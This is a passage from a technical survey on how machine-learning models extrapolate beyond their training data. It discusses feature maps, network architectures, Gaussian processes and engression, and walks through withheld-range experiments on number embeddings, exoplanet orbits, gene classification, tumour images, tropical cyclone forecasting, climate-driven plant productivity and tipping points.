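| Neural network | sin x, cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x, cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | the series alone | not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | the series with sin x, cos x | not reported | 1.0% |

The pair (sin x, cos x) is a feature map, a transformation of the raw input. It places x and x + 2π at the same point on a circle, so every test case falls where the training cases already cover the circle. Extrapolation in x becomes interpolation on the circle. The comparison is generous because sin x is also the function to be learned. It shows how much a correct assumption helps, but not whether a network could have found that assumption on its own.

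TimesFM did fairly well from the series alone because it tends to continue wavy series as waves. When Aguilar and colleagues gave it values from the polynomial, it again forecast something close to a sine wave, which differed by 9.5% from the sine and by 99.8% from the polynomial that had generated the data. By contrast, SINDy, a method that looks for a short formula, continued the polynomial perfectly when it worked with powers of x but missed the sine by more than 9,999%.

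The same happened with the functions x² and 4^(x − 1), which are both 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2 but reach 100 and 262,144 at x = 10. A straight line fitted to log x and log y, using noisy points from x² between x = 1 and x = 2, predicted x² up to x = 10 with an error of 3.2%. When the points came from the exponential function, the same method still predicted something close to x², with an error of almost 100%. The paper then repeats the comparison on scientific data.

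### What each kind of model does beyond its data

Every model produces some prediction outside its training range, and that prediction depends heavily on how the model is built. The table gives rough predictions for the bicycle scheme at 40 °C, assuming each model fits the records up to 30 °C well.

| Model | Likely prediction at 40 °C |
|---|---|
| ReLU network | About 1,400, and rising |
| Network with bounded units | Somewhat above 1,100, and levelling off |
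| Random forest | About 1,100 |
| Gaussian process with a prior mean of 800 | About 800 |

Above its threshold, a ReLU unit's output rises in a straight line. Beyond the last threshold, no unit switches on or off, so the weighted sum of their outputs is also a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line in every direction from the origin. In the paper's experiments, this happened almost immediately outside the range of the training data. The networks therefore failed to continue quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They continued linear functions correctly if the training data extended in every direction from the origin, but made much larger errors if one input had always been positive or had never varied.

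Rocha and colleagues later found that the predictions of networks using GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit flattens out on one side. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in a layer to a standard mean and spread. They proved that one such step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average prediction within a finite limit, however extreme the input. Without it, some training sets make the predictions grow without limit. In their tests on small networks, predictions with layer normalisation soon levelled off. This levelling off is useful for a robot arm, where a huge output could be dangerous, but it makes the predictions wrong if the trend continues.

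Networks with bounded units, such as tanh, level off far from zero because each unit's output approaches a fixed limit (−1 or 1 for tanh), so the weighted sum approaches a constant. The network that Aguilar and colleagues trained on raw x had bounded units, and its predictions flattened while the sine wave continued to oscillate.

A decision tree sorts cases by comparing their inputs with thresholds set from the training data. All temperatures above the highest threshold fall into the same group, so 31 °C and 45 °C get the same prediction. A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions also stay constant beyond the training range. Shen and Meinshausen (2023) point out in *Engression* that this can be an advantage, because the predictions never leave the range of observed outcomes.

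A Gaussian process starts from a default prediction, the prior mean *m*, and adjusts it according to how similar the new case is to each training case:

prediction for x = m + k(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − m)

Here k(x, X) lists the similarities between the new case and the training cases, K contains the similarities among the training cases, and y lists their outcomes. Common similarity functions fall to zero with distance, so the adjustment vanishes and the prediction returns to *m*. Suppose the only training day had 1,100 hires at 30 °C, the prior mean *m* is 800, and the similarity at a distance of *d* degrees is exp(−d²/18). The prediction is 982 at 33 °C and 801 at 40 °C. Some similarities do not fade, such as one that repeats every week. Ziomek and colleagues use the fact that very wide trained networks follow the same formula on average, with a similarity determined by their architecture. In a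 ReLU network without layer normalisation, that similarity grows with the size of the input, so the predictions can become extreme.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) found that networks working on images and text often behave more like the Gaussian process. Across eight datasets, predictions moved towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the best answer for a model that ignores its input, such as the average outcome or the overall frequency of each class. Unfamiliar inputs were a weaker match for the patterns that the network's weights respond to, so their embeddings shrank in the later layers. The network's output then came mostly from its biases, the fixed numbers it adds at each layer. Exceptions include images deliberately altered to fool the network.

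A designer can exploit this drift toward a constant prediction. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns −3.5 on average, so a network whose predictions drift to these averages will decline to answer.

Xu and colleagues' work seems to contradict this because they studied a different way of leaving the training data. They used increasingly large inputs, as when the temperature rises past every recorded value. Kang and colleagues rotated digits, added noise or replaced photographs with sketches, which changes the content of an image much more than the size of the numbers that represent it.

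### Assumptions that license extrapolation

Shen and Meinshausen define extrapolation uncertainty as the largest possible disagreement, at a point outside the range, between two models that satisfy the same assumptions and agree inside the range. It is zero for straight lines, because two lines that coincide between 10 and 30 °C coincide everywhere, but it has no limit for arbitrary smooth curves. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) similarly concludes that models built on hidden concepts need assumptions that tie unseen conditions to observed ones in order to extrapolate.

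If a pattern repeats exactly and its period is known, one or two cycles can be enough to predict the rest. Aguilar and colleagues tested the effect of a slightly wrong period in a task with two periodic inputs. With the correct frequency, the typical error outside the training window was 0.008. With a frequency 10% too low, it was 0.258, and with no periodic map, it was 0.554. Inside the window, the wrong frequency had a slightly lower error than the right one, so the fit there did not show that the frequency was wrong.

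A partly correct map can be worse than no map. In a task where four periodic inputs acted jointly, applying the map to only one, two or three of them produced errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for no map. Even a correct map needs enough data. With six inputs, training on 729 points gave worse predictions than using the average, while 15,625 points were enough to explain 99% of the variation. A real cycle can also change, as the weekly pattern of bicycle hires would if many offices closed on Mondays.

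Suppose sunshine adds 200 hires and a weekend adds 300. If the effects are additive, a model can predict 500 extra hires on a sunny weekend, even if the records contain no sunny weekends. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) proves a version of this for interventions, such as doses of several drugs, that shift hidden variables by amounts that add up. A model can then predict the effect of a new intervention if it is a linear combination of the tested ones, but it cannot predict the effect of a drug that no experiment has included. The assumption fails when effects interact, as they would if sunny weekends brought in tourists. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) allows some interactions and shows that varying one input at a time can still determine the effects of unseen combinations, but only if random noise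 enters the different interactions in different ways.

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) assumes, among other conditions, that a new case's shift from the training conditions is not too large relative to the gap between its class and the others. For example, a photograph slightly darker than any in training would still be recognisable. A researcher who relies on this assumption has to know the size of both the shift and the gap.

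**Monotonicity and noise in the input.** Shen and Meinshausen's method, engression, uses randomness that most methods average away. Regression models usually assume Y = g(X) + η, where g is the curve to be learned and η is noise. The noise then moves each observation up or down and carries no information about g outside the range of the training data. Shen and Meinshausen instead consider Y = g(X + η), where the noise is added to the input before g is applied. Some outcomes recorded at the edge of the range then come from parts of the curve beyond it.

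For example, let g(x) = x², with inputs between 1 and 2 and noise spread evenly between −1 and 1 added to them. At x = 1.2, the 90th percentile of the outcomes is 4, which is also the median outcome at x = 2, so the 90th percentile of the noise is the gap between these inputs, 0.8. At x = 2, the 90th percentile of the outcomes is 7.84, so g(2.8) must be 7.84, although no input was above 2. With more noise, the method can recover g further beyond the observed inputs. It works because g always increases, so percentiles of the noise correspond to percentiles of the outcome. It also requires a model of the whole distribution of outcomes, not only the average.

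Shen and Meinshausen report that noise of this kind suits many real datasets. *ANGLE* (2026) extends their method to outcomes that are angles, such as compass directions. If the noise instead comes from a faulty counter at the docking stations, it is added after the curve is applied and gives no information about hotter days. In the cases Shen and Meinshausen analysed, engression then falls back on a straight line, a sensible default. Monotonicity may also fail, since hires could rise up to 35 °C and then fall. None of these assumptions protects against a relation shift, such as a bus strike.

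### Whether more data or larger pretrained models remove the problem

More data from the same range can help if the candidate processes differ slightly inside it. For the sine and its polynomial with noise of 0.1, Proposition 1 implies that a test could be 95% reliable only with at least about 42,000 points. The model must also be able to express the right continuation. When Rocha and colleagues increased the number of training points for a small ReLU network on x² from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the network placed its bends better. Outside the range, the network still continued in a straight line.

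Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the objection in *TabularMath*. They turned 114 school and competition mathematics problems into programs, each of which generated a table of inputs and exact answers. They held out random rows in one test and the 20% of rows with the largest answers in the other. In most of these large-answer rows, each input was still within its training range, so the main difference from the training data was the size of the answer.

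On the school problems, with 128 rows per table, TabPFN v2.5 got 39.5% of the random rows right to the nearest whole number, but only 7.8% of the large-answer rows. With 16 times as many rows, its accuracy rose by 22.5 percentage points on the random rows and 0.4 points on the large-answer rows. Four kinds of tree ensemble got almost no large answers right.

The result looks better when measured by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average of the test answers. TabPFN's median R² for large answers was 0.76. It followed the trend but missed the exact values, which may be good enough for forecasting bicycle hires but not for calculating a tax bill.

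The tables contained enough information to find most of the rules. PySR, a program that searches for formulas made from basic arithmetic, got 76.1% of the large answers exactly right from the same rows. It assumes that a short arithmetic formula exists, which is true of most school problems. On the competition problems, which are often less direct, it got 15.7% right, and no method exceeded about 18%.

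TabPFN's weakness comes from its training. According to *From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts the model to forecasting, pretraining split each synthetic table at random into known and unknown rows. The unknown answers therefore usually lay within the range of the known ones, and the model got little training in continuing a trend. *TabPFN* (2025) is more favourable to such models and finds that simple uses of TabPFN can beat specialised methods on some statistical problems, but also warns that the pretraining data may not match the task.

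Pretraining on other material can supply better assumptions. The language model GPT-OSS-120B, given the same small tables as text, got 39.2% of the large answers right, far more than TabPFN, and stronger language models may do better. TimesFM's tendency to predict waves likewise suits the many real series that have daily or yearly cycles. A larger or more varied pretraining set is more likely to include something like the new case, but a user still has to find out whether the model's continuation is right for the process being predicted.

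## Experiments that withhold part of the range

It is often unclear why a model fails on new cases. The cases may be unlike the training data or hard for any model to predict, or the relation between inputs and outcome may have changed. Researchers can separate these explanations by removing a known part of the range from the training data, training a model on the rest and testing it on the part they removed.

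Suppose the bicycle scheme has records up to 30 °C. An engineer sets aside some of the days above 25 °C for testing, then trains one model on all the remaining records and a second on the same records without the days above 25 °C. If only the second model does badly on the test days, hot days must be predictable, and the missing hot days are the likely cause. The second model also had fewer days to learn from, so the engineer trains a third model that keeps the hot days but leaves out the same number of cooler days, chosen at random. If the third model predicts the test days well, a general shortage of data cannot explain the second model's failure. Proposition 1 does not limit this test, because the test days are outside the second model's training range.

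Of the experiments below, only the one on tropical storms has all these controls.

### Numbers, analogies and positions

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, tested whether the embeddings of number words and digits represent how large the numbers are. They trained a small network to pick the largest of five numbers from their embeddings, using numbers from 0 to 150 for training and numbers above 150 for testing. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. For comparison, the first column of results comes from a separate experiment in which the training and test numbers were both between 0 and 99.

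| Embedding | Inside the range | 151 to 160 | 151 to 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec (one vector per word) | 90% | 14% | 11% |
| BERT (built from word fragments) | 95% | 35% | 14% |
| ELMo (built from characters) | 98% | 65% | 38% |
| Character network trained for the task | 98% | 88% | 82% |

The word2vec vectors came from ordinary text, which contains plenty of numbers above 150. When Wallace and colleagues trained the small network on most of the numbers from 0 to 999 and tested it on the rest, it picked the largest number 78% of the time. The vectors therefore contained information about the size of larger numbers, but a network trained only up to 150 had not learned to use it. An embedding can hold the right information and still lead to wrong predictions if the next stage of the model was trained on too narrow a range.

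In another test, the network learned to recover a number's value from its embedding, training on numbers between −500 and 500. For numbers above 500, its predictions from BERT embeddings mostly stayed near the highest training value, while its predictions from word2vec embeddings fell as the true numbers rose.

The same weakness affected a complete system that answered questions about short passages. On questions about the largest or smallest item, its score fell from 67.7 to 32.0 out of 100 when the researchers multiplied the numbers in the passages by factors of 11 to 100. Training on extra passages with altered numbers could double the score on large numbers, but it did so by extending the training range to larger numbers. These systems are far smaller than current language models, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

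In *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation*, Webb, Dulberg and colleagues (2020) tried to change the embedding so that a new range would resemble the old one. Their puzzles took the form "A is to B as C is to D", with pictures of green squares that differed in size, brightness or position. The network trained on small, dim squares in the upper left of the picture, and the tests moved step by step towards large, bright squares in the lower right. Each puzzle had seven possible answers, so guessing would be right 14% of the time.

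Their method, context normalisation, takes each number in the embeddings of a puzzle's four pictures, subtracts the average over the four and divides by the standard deviation. If the values are 2, 4, 3 and 5, the results are −1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and 1.34. The results are the same for 32, 34, 33 and 35, and for 20, 40, 30 and 50. The later layers therefore receive information about how the pictures differ from one another but not about how large the values are.

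Without normalisation, accuracy fell from 95% in the training region to 24% in the nearest new region and 17% in the farthest. With normalisation, accuracy in the same regions was 99%, 77% and 62%. The remaining decline is understandable because the layers that produce the embeddings still had to process squares unlike any in training.

Context normalisation also requires the designer to know which pictures belong together. When Webb and colleagues normalised over groups of five pictures, which mixed neighbouring puzzles, accuracy was only 55% even in the training region. The method also discards absolute size, which some tasks need. When the task was to draw the next picture of a moving square, the researchers had to restore the size afterwards.

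Aguilar and colleagues trained networks to label symbols at the first 256 positions in a sequence, then tested them on the next 128. Many language models add a position embedding to each word's embedding so that the network can use word order. In this experiment the symbols were random, and the correct label for each depended only on its position, in a pattern that repeated every 64 positions. Guessing would be wrong 99.6% of the time.

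A transformer, the usual design for language models, made no errors on the training positions when it learned a separate vector for each one. It was wrong 97.7% of the time on later positions, whose vectors it had never trained. An embedding built with the correct period gave no errors in either range.

The researchers also let the transformer learn the frequencies of its position embedding. In one version, all three training runs made no errors inside the training range, but the average error outside it was 66.7%, with a standard deviation of 47.1 points. These figures are consistent with one run at 0% error and two at 100%. The runs differed only in their random seeds, so whether the network found an embedding that worked on later positions depended on chance.

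### Planets, genes and tumours

Aguilar and colleagues applied the same approach to four scientific problems. In the simplest, a simulated chemical reaction, models had to predict how fast two concentrations change. A neural network trained on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 had an error of 24.4% when tested on other values between 0 and 2. A linear model that received the product of the two concentrations as an extra input had no error, because the simulation used exactly that product. A neural network with the same extra input still had an error of 16.9%.

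The planetary test used real records from NASA's Exoplanet Archive. The models learned to use a planet's distance from its star and the star's mass to predict how long the planet takes to complete an orbit. They trained on 1,881 planets closer to their stars than 0.5 astronomical units, half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and were then tested on 481 planets between 0.5 and 20 units away.

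Kepler's third law gives the answer. With the period T in years, the distance a in astronomical units and the mass M in multiples of the Sun's,

T = a^1.5 / M^0.5, so log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M

A planet 0.25 astronomical units from a star like the Sun takes about 46 days to complete an orbit, while one at 4 astronomical units takes 8 years. A plot of orbital period against distance is curved, but it becomes a straight line when both are converted to logarithms. The table shows the errors on distant planets for four models, including SINDy, which searches for a short formula, and TabPFN, the pretrained model for tabular data.

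| Inputs | Linear model | SINDy | Neural network | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, mass | 63.1% | 165.2% | 79.0% | 70.3% |
| Log distance, mass | 14.1% | over 9,999% | 58.2% | 20.8% |
| Distance, log mass | over 9,999% | 99.9% | 86.1% | 7,188.4% |
| Log distance, log mass | 3.8% | 2.1% | 60.9% | 27.6% |

Aguilar and colleagues highlight the contrast between errors of 79.0% and 2.1%, but those two results come from different inputs and different models. With the right inputs, the neural network's error was still 60.9%. Even in logarithms, the distant planets lie beyond the training range, where this network's predictions level off. The linear model continued the straight line and estimated the exponents as 1.493 and −0.493, very close to the true values.

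As with the periodic inputs, a partly right transformation could be much worse than none. Taking the logarithm of the mass alone raised TabPFN's error from 70.3% to 7,188.4% and the linear model's from 63.1% to over 9,999%. This is probably because these models were fitting the logarithm of the period to the raw distance. A straight line then implies that the period grows exponentially with distance, which causes very large errors when the test distances are up to 40 times the training limit. Taking the logarithm of the distance alone helped three of the models but ruined SINDy's predictions.

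A model's error inside the training range did not always indicate that it would fail outside it. TabPFN's error inside the range was 4.3% or 4.4% with all four sets of inputs, but its error on distant planets ranged from 20.8% to 7,188.4%. In the linear model's worst case, the error was already high inside the range, at 83.1%.

The planetary data may overstate how well the correct formula fits. Astronomers often calculate a planet's orbital distance by applying Kepler's law to its period, so the catalogue can follow the law more closely than independent measurements would.

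In the gene test, models classified stretches of 300 DNA letters by whether they came from a part of the genome that codes for proteins. The models were trained on nine chromosomes of baker's yeast, then tested without further training on another yeast chromosome and five other species. The species differ in GC content, the share of DNA letters that are G or C.

One model was a small transformer with ordinary position embeddings. Another also received features based on the genetic code, which nearly all living things share. Cells read coding DNA in groups of three letters, so it has a statistical pattern with a period of three. Coding DNA also rarely contains a "stop" group before the end of a gene, and the amino acids it encodes occur in characteristic proportions.

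| Species | GC content | AUC, ordinary model | AUC, with genetic-code features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker's yeast | 38% | 0.745 | 0.962 |
| Fission yeast | 36% | 0.823 | 0.953 |
| *Bacillus subtilis* | 44% | 0.667 | 0.926 |
| *Escherichia coli* | 50% | 0.599 | 0.839 |
| Malaria parasite | 19% | 0.606 | 0.960 |
| Tuberculosis bacterium | 65% | 0.459 | 0.750 |

The ordinary model did better on fission yeast than on baker's yeast, so a new species was not a problem in itself. Its AUC tended to fall as GC content moved away from that of baker's yeast, and on the tuberculosis bacterium the model did slightly worse than guessing. This suggests the model had partly learned to compare DNA by its mix of letters, which doesn't mark genes in the same way in every species. The genetic-code features helped on every species, including baker's yeast, so only part of the gain concerns extrapolation.

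The tumour test gives clearer evidence about the cause of failure. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network to find cancer in small pictures of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals. Its AUC was 0.998 on new pictures from the same hospitals. On pictures from a hospital left out of training, its AUC averaged 0.754 over five training runs.

Hospitals dye tissue in slightly different ways, and the unseen hospital's pictures differed in average colour from the training pictures by about three standard deviations. The researchers used a model of how dyes absorb light to recolour every picture to match the dye colours of a single training picture, then retrained the network on the recoloured pictures. Recolouring reduced the difference to 0.4 standard deviations, and the retrained network's AUC at the unseen hospital rose to 0.984.

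Colour was probably the main reason for the failure, since correcting it closed nearly all the gap. The network had learned a similarity that depended on a hospital's dyes as well as on the tissue. Rescaling the colours within each picture, without modelling the physics of the dyes, gave an AUC of 0.987. Applying one fixed colour change to every picture reduced the AUC to 0.631, so the correction had to adapt to each picture. The experiment held out only one hospital, and another might differ in ways that no colour correction can repair.

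### Removing strong storms from the weather record

The most thorough experiment of this kind concerns tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a weather model trained on data containing only weak storms can forecast strong ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

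The experiment used FourCastNet, a neural network that takes the state of the global atmosphere and predicts its state six hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the network extends the forecast to several days. The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

The standard scale for these storms runs from Category 1 to Category 5. The researchers measured strength by the air pressure at a storm's centre, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5. The researchers prepared five training sets.

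| Version | Data removed before training |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong storms | All times with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, about 25% of the data |
| Random removal | The same amount of data, but no times with strong storms |
| No strong Pacific storms | Times with such pressures in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong Atlantic storms | Times with such pressures in the tropical North Atlantic |

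The researchers trained each version five times from different random starting weights, which gave 25 models. Each model took about a week to train on four specialised processors. They tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. For each storm and starting time, each model made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, which gave 255 forecasts per version.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal versions reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering. The pressure in these forecasts stayed above 980 hPa for all five days, which corresponds to a Category 3 storm.

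The 20 storms together showed the same pattern. Sun and colleagues started one set of forecasts a day before each storm crossed the 988 hPa threshold. In the version trained without strong storms, the predicted storms strengthened somewhat on the first day but slowed sharply near the threshold. The typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa, while the real storms fell below 970 hPa, so it missed their peak strength by about 10 hPa or more.

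Another set of forecasts started a day after each storm had crossed the threshold, so the model's input already contained a storm stronger than any tropical storm in its training data. The model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few individual forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The full version also tended to make storms too weak, but it followed their development fairly well. The random-removal version did about as well, so having 25% less data cannot explain the failure. The version trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, the paths of the Category 5 storms and the strength of weaker storms. A forecaster who checked only those scores would have had no reason to distrust it. Its errors were especially dangerous because it predicted moderate storms where devastating ones occurred.

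This version's training data still contained many storms outside the tropics with central pressures below 988 hPa, but these examples of low pressure did not help the model. Such storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Winds grow much stronger as the pressure falls in the tropics, but the link is weaker elsewhere.

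The researchers also checked whether the forecasts satisfied a physical balance. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the low pressure nearly equals the outward forces due to the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation. Forecasts from both the full version and the version without strong storms broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, so the full version could forecast strong storms without reproducing it. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples were the main cause of the failure, and that forcing a model to satisfy the balance might not fix it.

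### Transfer from elsewhere

The versions whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better. Without strong Pacific storms, FourCastNet still predicted that all the tested Pacific storms would strengthen, and many of its forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific storms, it did about as well as the full version. The version without strong Atlantic storms had similar success in the Atlantic.

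The model had not seen storms this strong in one ocean, but it had seen equally strong ones in another and transferred what it learned there. The result surprised Sun and colleagues because the inputs implicitly reveal location, so a network could have learned separate rules for each ocean.

Transfer from Atlantic to Pacific storms is an example of a learned similarity working as intended. To apply what it learned in the Atlantic, the model must treat storms in the two oceans as alike in the features that govern how they strengthen, despite differences in latitude, coastline and surrounding winds. Merging cases is useful when the lost difference is irrelevant, such as the ocean's name, but it does harm if the difference matters later, as with the cat and the mouse. The evidence for this similarity comes from the forecasts, as the researchers did not measure distances between the storms' embeddings.

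The two single-ocean versions also had different amounts of strong-storm data. The western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the data removed from the version without any strong storms, and the North Atlantic for about 9%, so the Atlantic test left most of the strong storms in the training data. Both single-ocean versions did worse than the full one, which could reflect differences between the oceans or the smaller number of examples. Training another version with the same number of strong storms removed at random from all oceans would help to separate these explanations.

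The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 may be a case of transfer outside a controlled experiment. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) examined forecasts of the rain from two weather models, GraphCast and FuXi. In ERA5, a 100 by 100 km area around the city received 60 mm of rain in 12 hours. The highest value there between 1979 and 2021, a period that includes the ERA5 training data of both models, was 33 mm.

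| Forecast | Highest 12-hour rainfall |
|---|---|
| ERA5 (what happened) | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |

GraphCast's rainfall forecast for Dubai clearly exceeded the local record. Sun and colleagues found many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere's training data. The northward flow of moisture was also unprecedented for Dubai but not for the hemisphere. They attribute GraphCast's success to transfer from those storms, which they call translocation, rather than to extrapolation from weaker rain in Dubai.

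To support this explanation, the researchers measured which parts of the globe affect GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai six hours ahead. Nearby conditions mattered most, but conditions as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific had some influence. This is weak evidence for transfer, because it shows which current conditions affect a forecast, not which past storms the model learned from. GraphCast also uses the same weights at every location, so training on a storm over Florida can change how it forecasts rain in Dubai even if the weather in one place doesn't affect the other.

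A more useful test used five storms of the same type between 2020 and 2023, each with at least 90 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's forecasts five days ahead reached only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm. If the model underestimates such heavy rain even inside its global training range, its success in Dubai probably did not come from extrapolating from weaker storms.

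FuXi's forecast one day ahead exceeded the local record, so its poor forecast five days ahead does not show that it was unable to do so. The researchers attribute most of the error to smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more easily than fine detail. The usual loss also penalises a forecast twice for putting heavy rain in slightly the wrong place, once for the rain that did not fall there and once for missing the rain that did fall. Training therefore favours smoother forecasts with lower peaks, especially at longer lead times.

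The Dubai explanation is still inferred from one event. Confirming it would require retraining GraphCast without the similar storms from other regions, which the researchers considered too expensive. A conventional physical model also forecast the rain fairly well, so this event may have been relatively easy to predict.

Both studies show why calling an event "unprecedented" requires specifying the area. An event that breaks every record in one city may be ordinary in the training data of a model that covers the whole world. A test of extrapolation from weaker events therefore has to use cases that are extreme relative to the entire training set.

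### How far these results reach

FourCastNet dates from 2022 and is deterministic, so it gives a single forecast for each starting state, while some newer models produce a range of possible outcomes. Sun and colleagues chose it because it was the first leading AI weather model that outsiders could train, and because newer ones cost much more to train. They expect other models to have the same weakness, since most learn in the same basic way from the same kind of data. They also cite a comparison in which FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones about as well as newer models did. These are reasons to test newer models, including those that combine a neural network with physical equations, but the experiment cannot show how they would perform.

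The size of the gap also matters. The model had to go from roughly Category 2 to Category 5, and it might have handled storms only slightly stronger than those in its training data. On Webb and colleagues' puzzles, even their best method lost accuracy as the squares moved further from the training region. Other kinds of extreme weather may also be easier to learn from weaker examples. A heatwave, for instance, may develop in much the same way at 38 °C as at 42 °C, but the storm experiment provides no evidence on this.

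Adding the missing cases can directly remedy some failures. Weighting rare storms more heavily during training cannot help if the data contain none. Sun and colleagues suggest using physical models to generate realistic strong storms and adding these to the training data. The machine-learning model's forecasts would then depend on how accurately the physical models represent such storms.

Withholding data mostly tests an input shift, so these experiments reveal little about relation shifts. Gravity acts the same way on near and distant planets, and removing earlier Category 5 storms from the training data did not change the physics of later ones. The researcher also has to decide in advance what to withhold. An engineer who removes the hottest days from the bicycle records can learn how the model performs on hot days, but not what it will predict during a bus strike.

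## Simulated futures: testing models on a climate or system that changes

Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, but it will take decades to learn whether a climate projection was realistic, as Benestad (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Downscaling Global Climate Model Future Projections*. Researchers therefore test machine-learning models on simulated futures. They run a simulator under present and future conditions, train a model on the simulated present, and compare its predictions with the simulated future. Climate researchers call these tests perfect-model experiments because they treat the simulator's output as the truth.

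A simulator can supply outcomes for conditions that have never occurred, but the results apply only to the simulated world. The test will miss any process that the simulator leaves out, even if that process will matter later. Benestad notes that regional climate models can disagree even when given the same large-scale conditions. Failure in such a test is therefore more informative than success, because a model that cannot extrapolate in a simple simulated world is unlikely to do better in the real one, while a model that succeeds may still fail if the real future changes in a different way.

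### Plants in a changed climate

In *Limitations of Machine Learning Models in Extrapolating to a Changing Climate*, Reimers, ElGhawi and colleagues (2025) used a simulator that fits on one line. It calculates gross primary production (GPP), the carbon dioxide that plants take up through photosynthesis:

GPP = ε_max(CO₂) × PAR × fPAR × f_Tmin × f_VPD × f_SM + noise

PAR is the sunlight that plants can use, fPAR describes the state of the vegetation, and ε_max is an efficiency that depends on carbon dioxide. The other three factors represent stress from low temperatures, dry air and dry soil. Unlike PAR and ε_max, fPAR and the three stress factors level off in extreme weather. Once the soil is wet enough, for example, more water makes no difference.

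The inputs came from a full climate model's simulations of the past and future. The training data ran from 1850 to the present and included wind speed, which has no effect on GPP in the formula. The four researchers each built a different model without knowing which input was which: a linear model, an ordinary neural network, an attention-based network and an LSTM, which carries a memory from one time step to the next.

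The researchers scored the models on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than always predicting the average. All four scored above 0.9 in cross-validation and above 0.7 on sites on other continents. In the changed climate, three scored below 0.6, which means they explained less than a third of the variation. The formula was the same throughout, so this was an input shift with no relation shift.

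In ordinary conditions, most of the models responded to the inputs by about the right amount, but they had not learned that the effects of some factors level off. The LSTM extrapolated best, which Reimers and colleagues attribute to its built-in maximum output. That maximum helps only where the real process also levels off. Each type of model had only one builder, so the ranking may partly reflect the builders' other choices.

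Limiting a model's output does not make its predictions accurate. *Energy-Stable Parametric Operator Inference across Regime Transitions* (2026) tested a model of rising fluid plumes with equations that rule out runaway growth. All 21 of its simulations outside the training range stayed bounded, but their errors grew with distance from the nearest training case.

### Predicting what happens after a tipping point

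Some systems change abruptly when a slowly changing condition crosses a threshold, called a tipping point. For example, a regular cycle may become chaotic, even though the earlier records contain only the cycle. Patel and Ott (2022) studied such changes in *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics* with reservoir computing, in which the connections inside a large random network stay fixed and training adjusts only the output layer. Like FourCastNet, their network used each prediction as the input for the next. It also received a steadily rising clock signal, but no information about the changing condition.

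Their main example was the Lorenz system, three equations that give a simplified description of convection. A parameter called ρ changed over time:

ρ(t) = 154 + 8 exp(t/100)

During training, which ended at t = 0, ρ rose from about 154 to 162 and the system followed a regular cycle. The cycle becomes chaotic near ρ = 166, a value ρ reaches at about t = 41. In 1,000 simulated runs, the network predicted the change to chaos and the range of values that followed, but it predicted the change late. At t = 60 the true systems were chaotic while the predicted ones were still cycling. By t = 80 both were chaotic.

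Other versions of the test had mixed results.

| Simulated system | Predicted the change? | Predicted what followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, fast drift | Yes, but late | Yes |
| Lorenz, very slow drift | No | No |
| Lorenz, very slow drift, with noise | Yes | Yes |
| Travelling waves | Yes | No |
| Travelling waves, with noise | Yes, with some error in timing | Yes |
| Lorenz, jump to a distant state | No | No |
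| Lorenz, jump to a distant state, with noise | Yes | No, predictions ran off to extreme values |

Patel and Ott attribute the pattern to how many different states the training data contained. With a fast drift, the cycle moved, so the data covered a band of states around it. With a slow drift, ρ rose only from 165.5 to 165.6, and the data covered little more than a single closed loop. Random noise repeatedly knocked the system off the loop, so the network's training data also included the system's behavior nearby.

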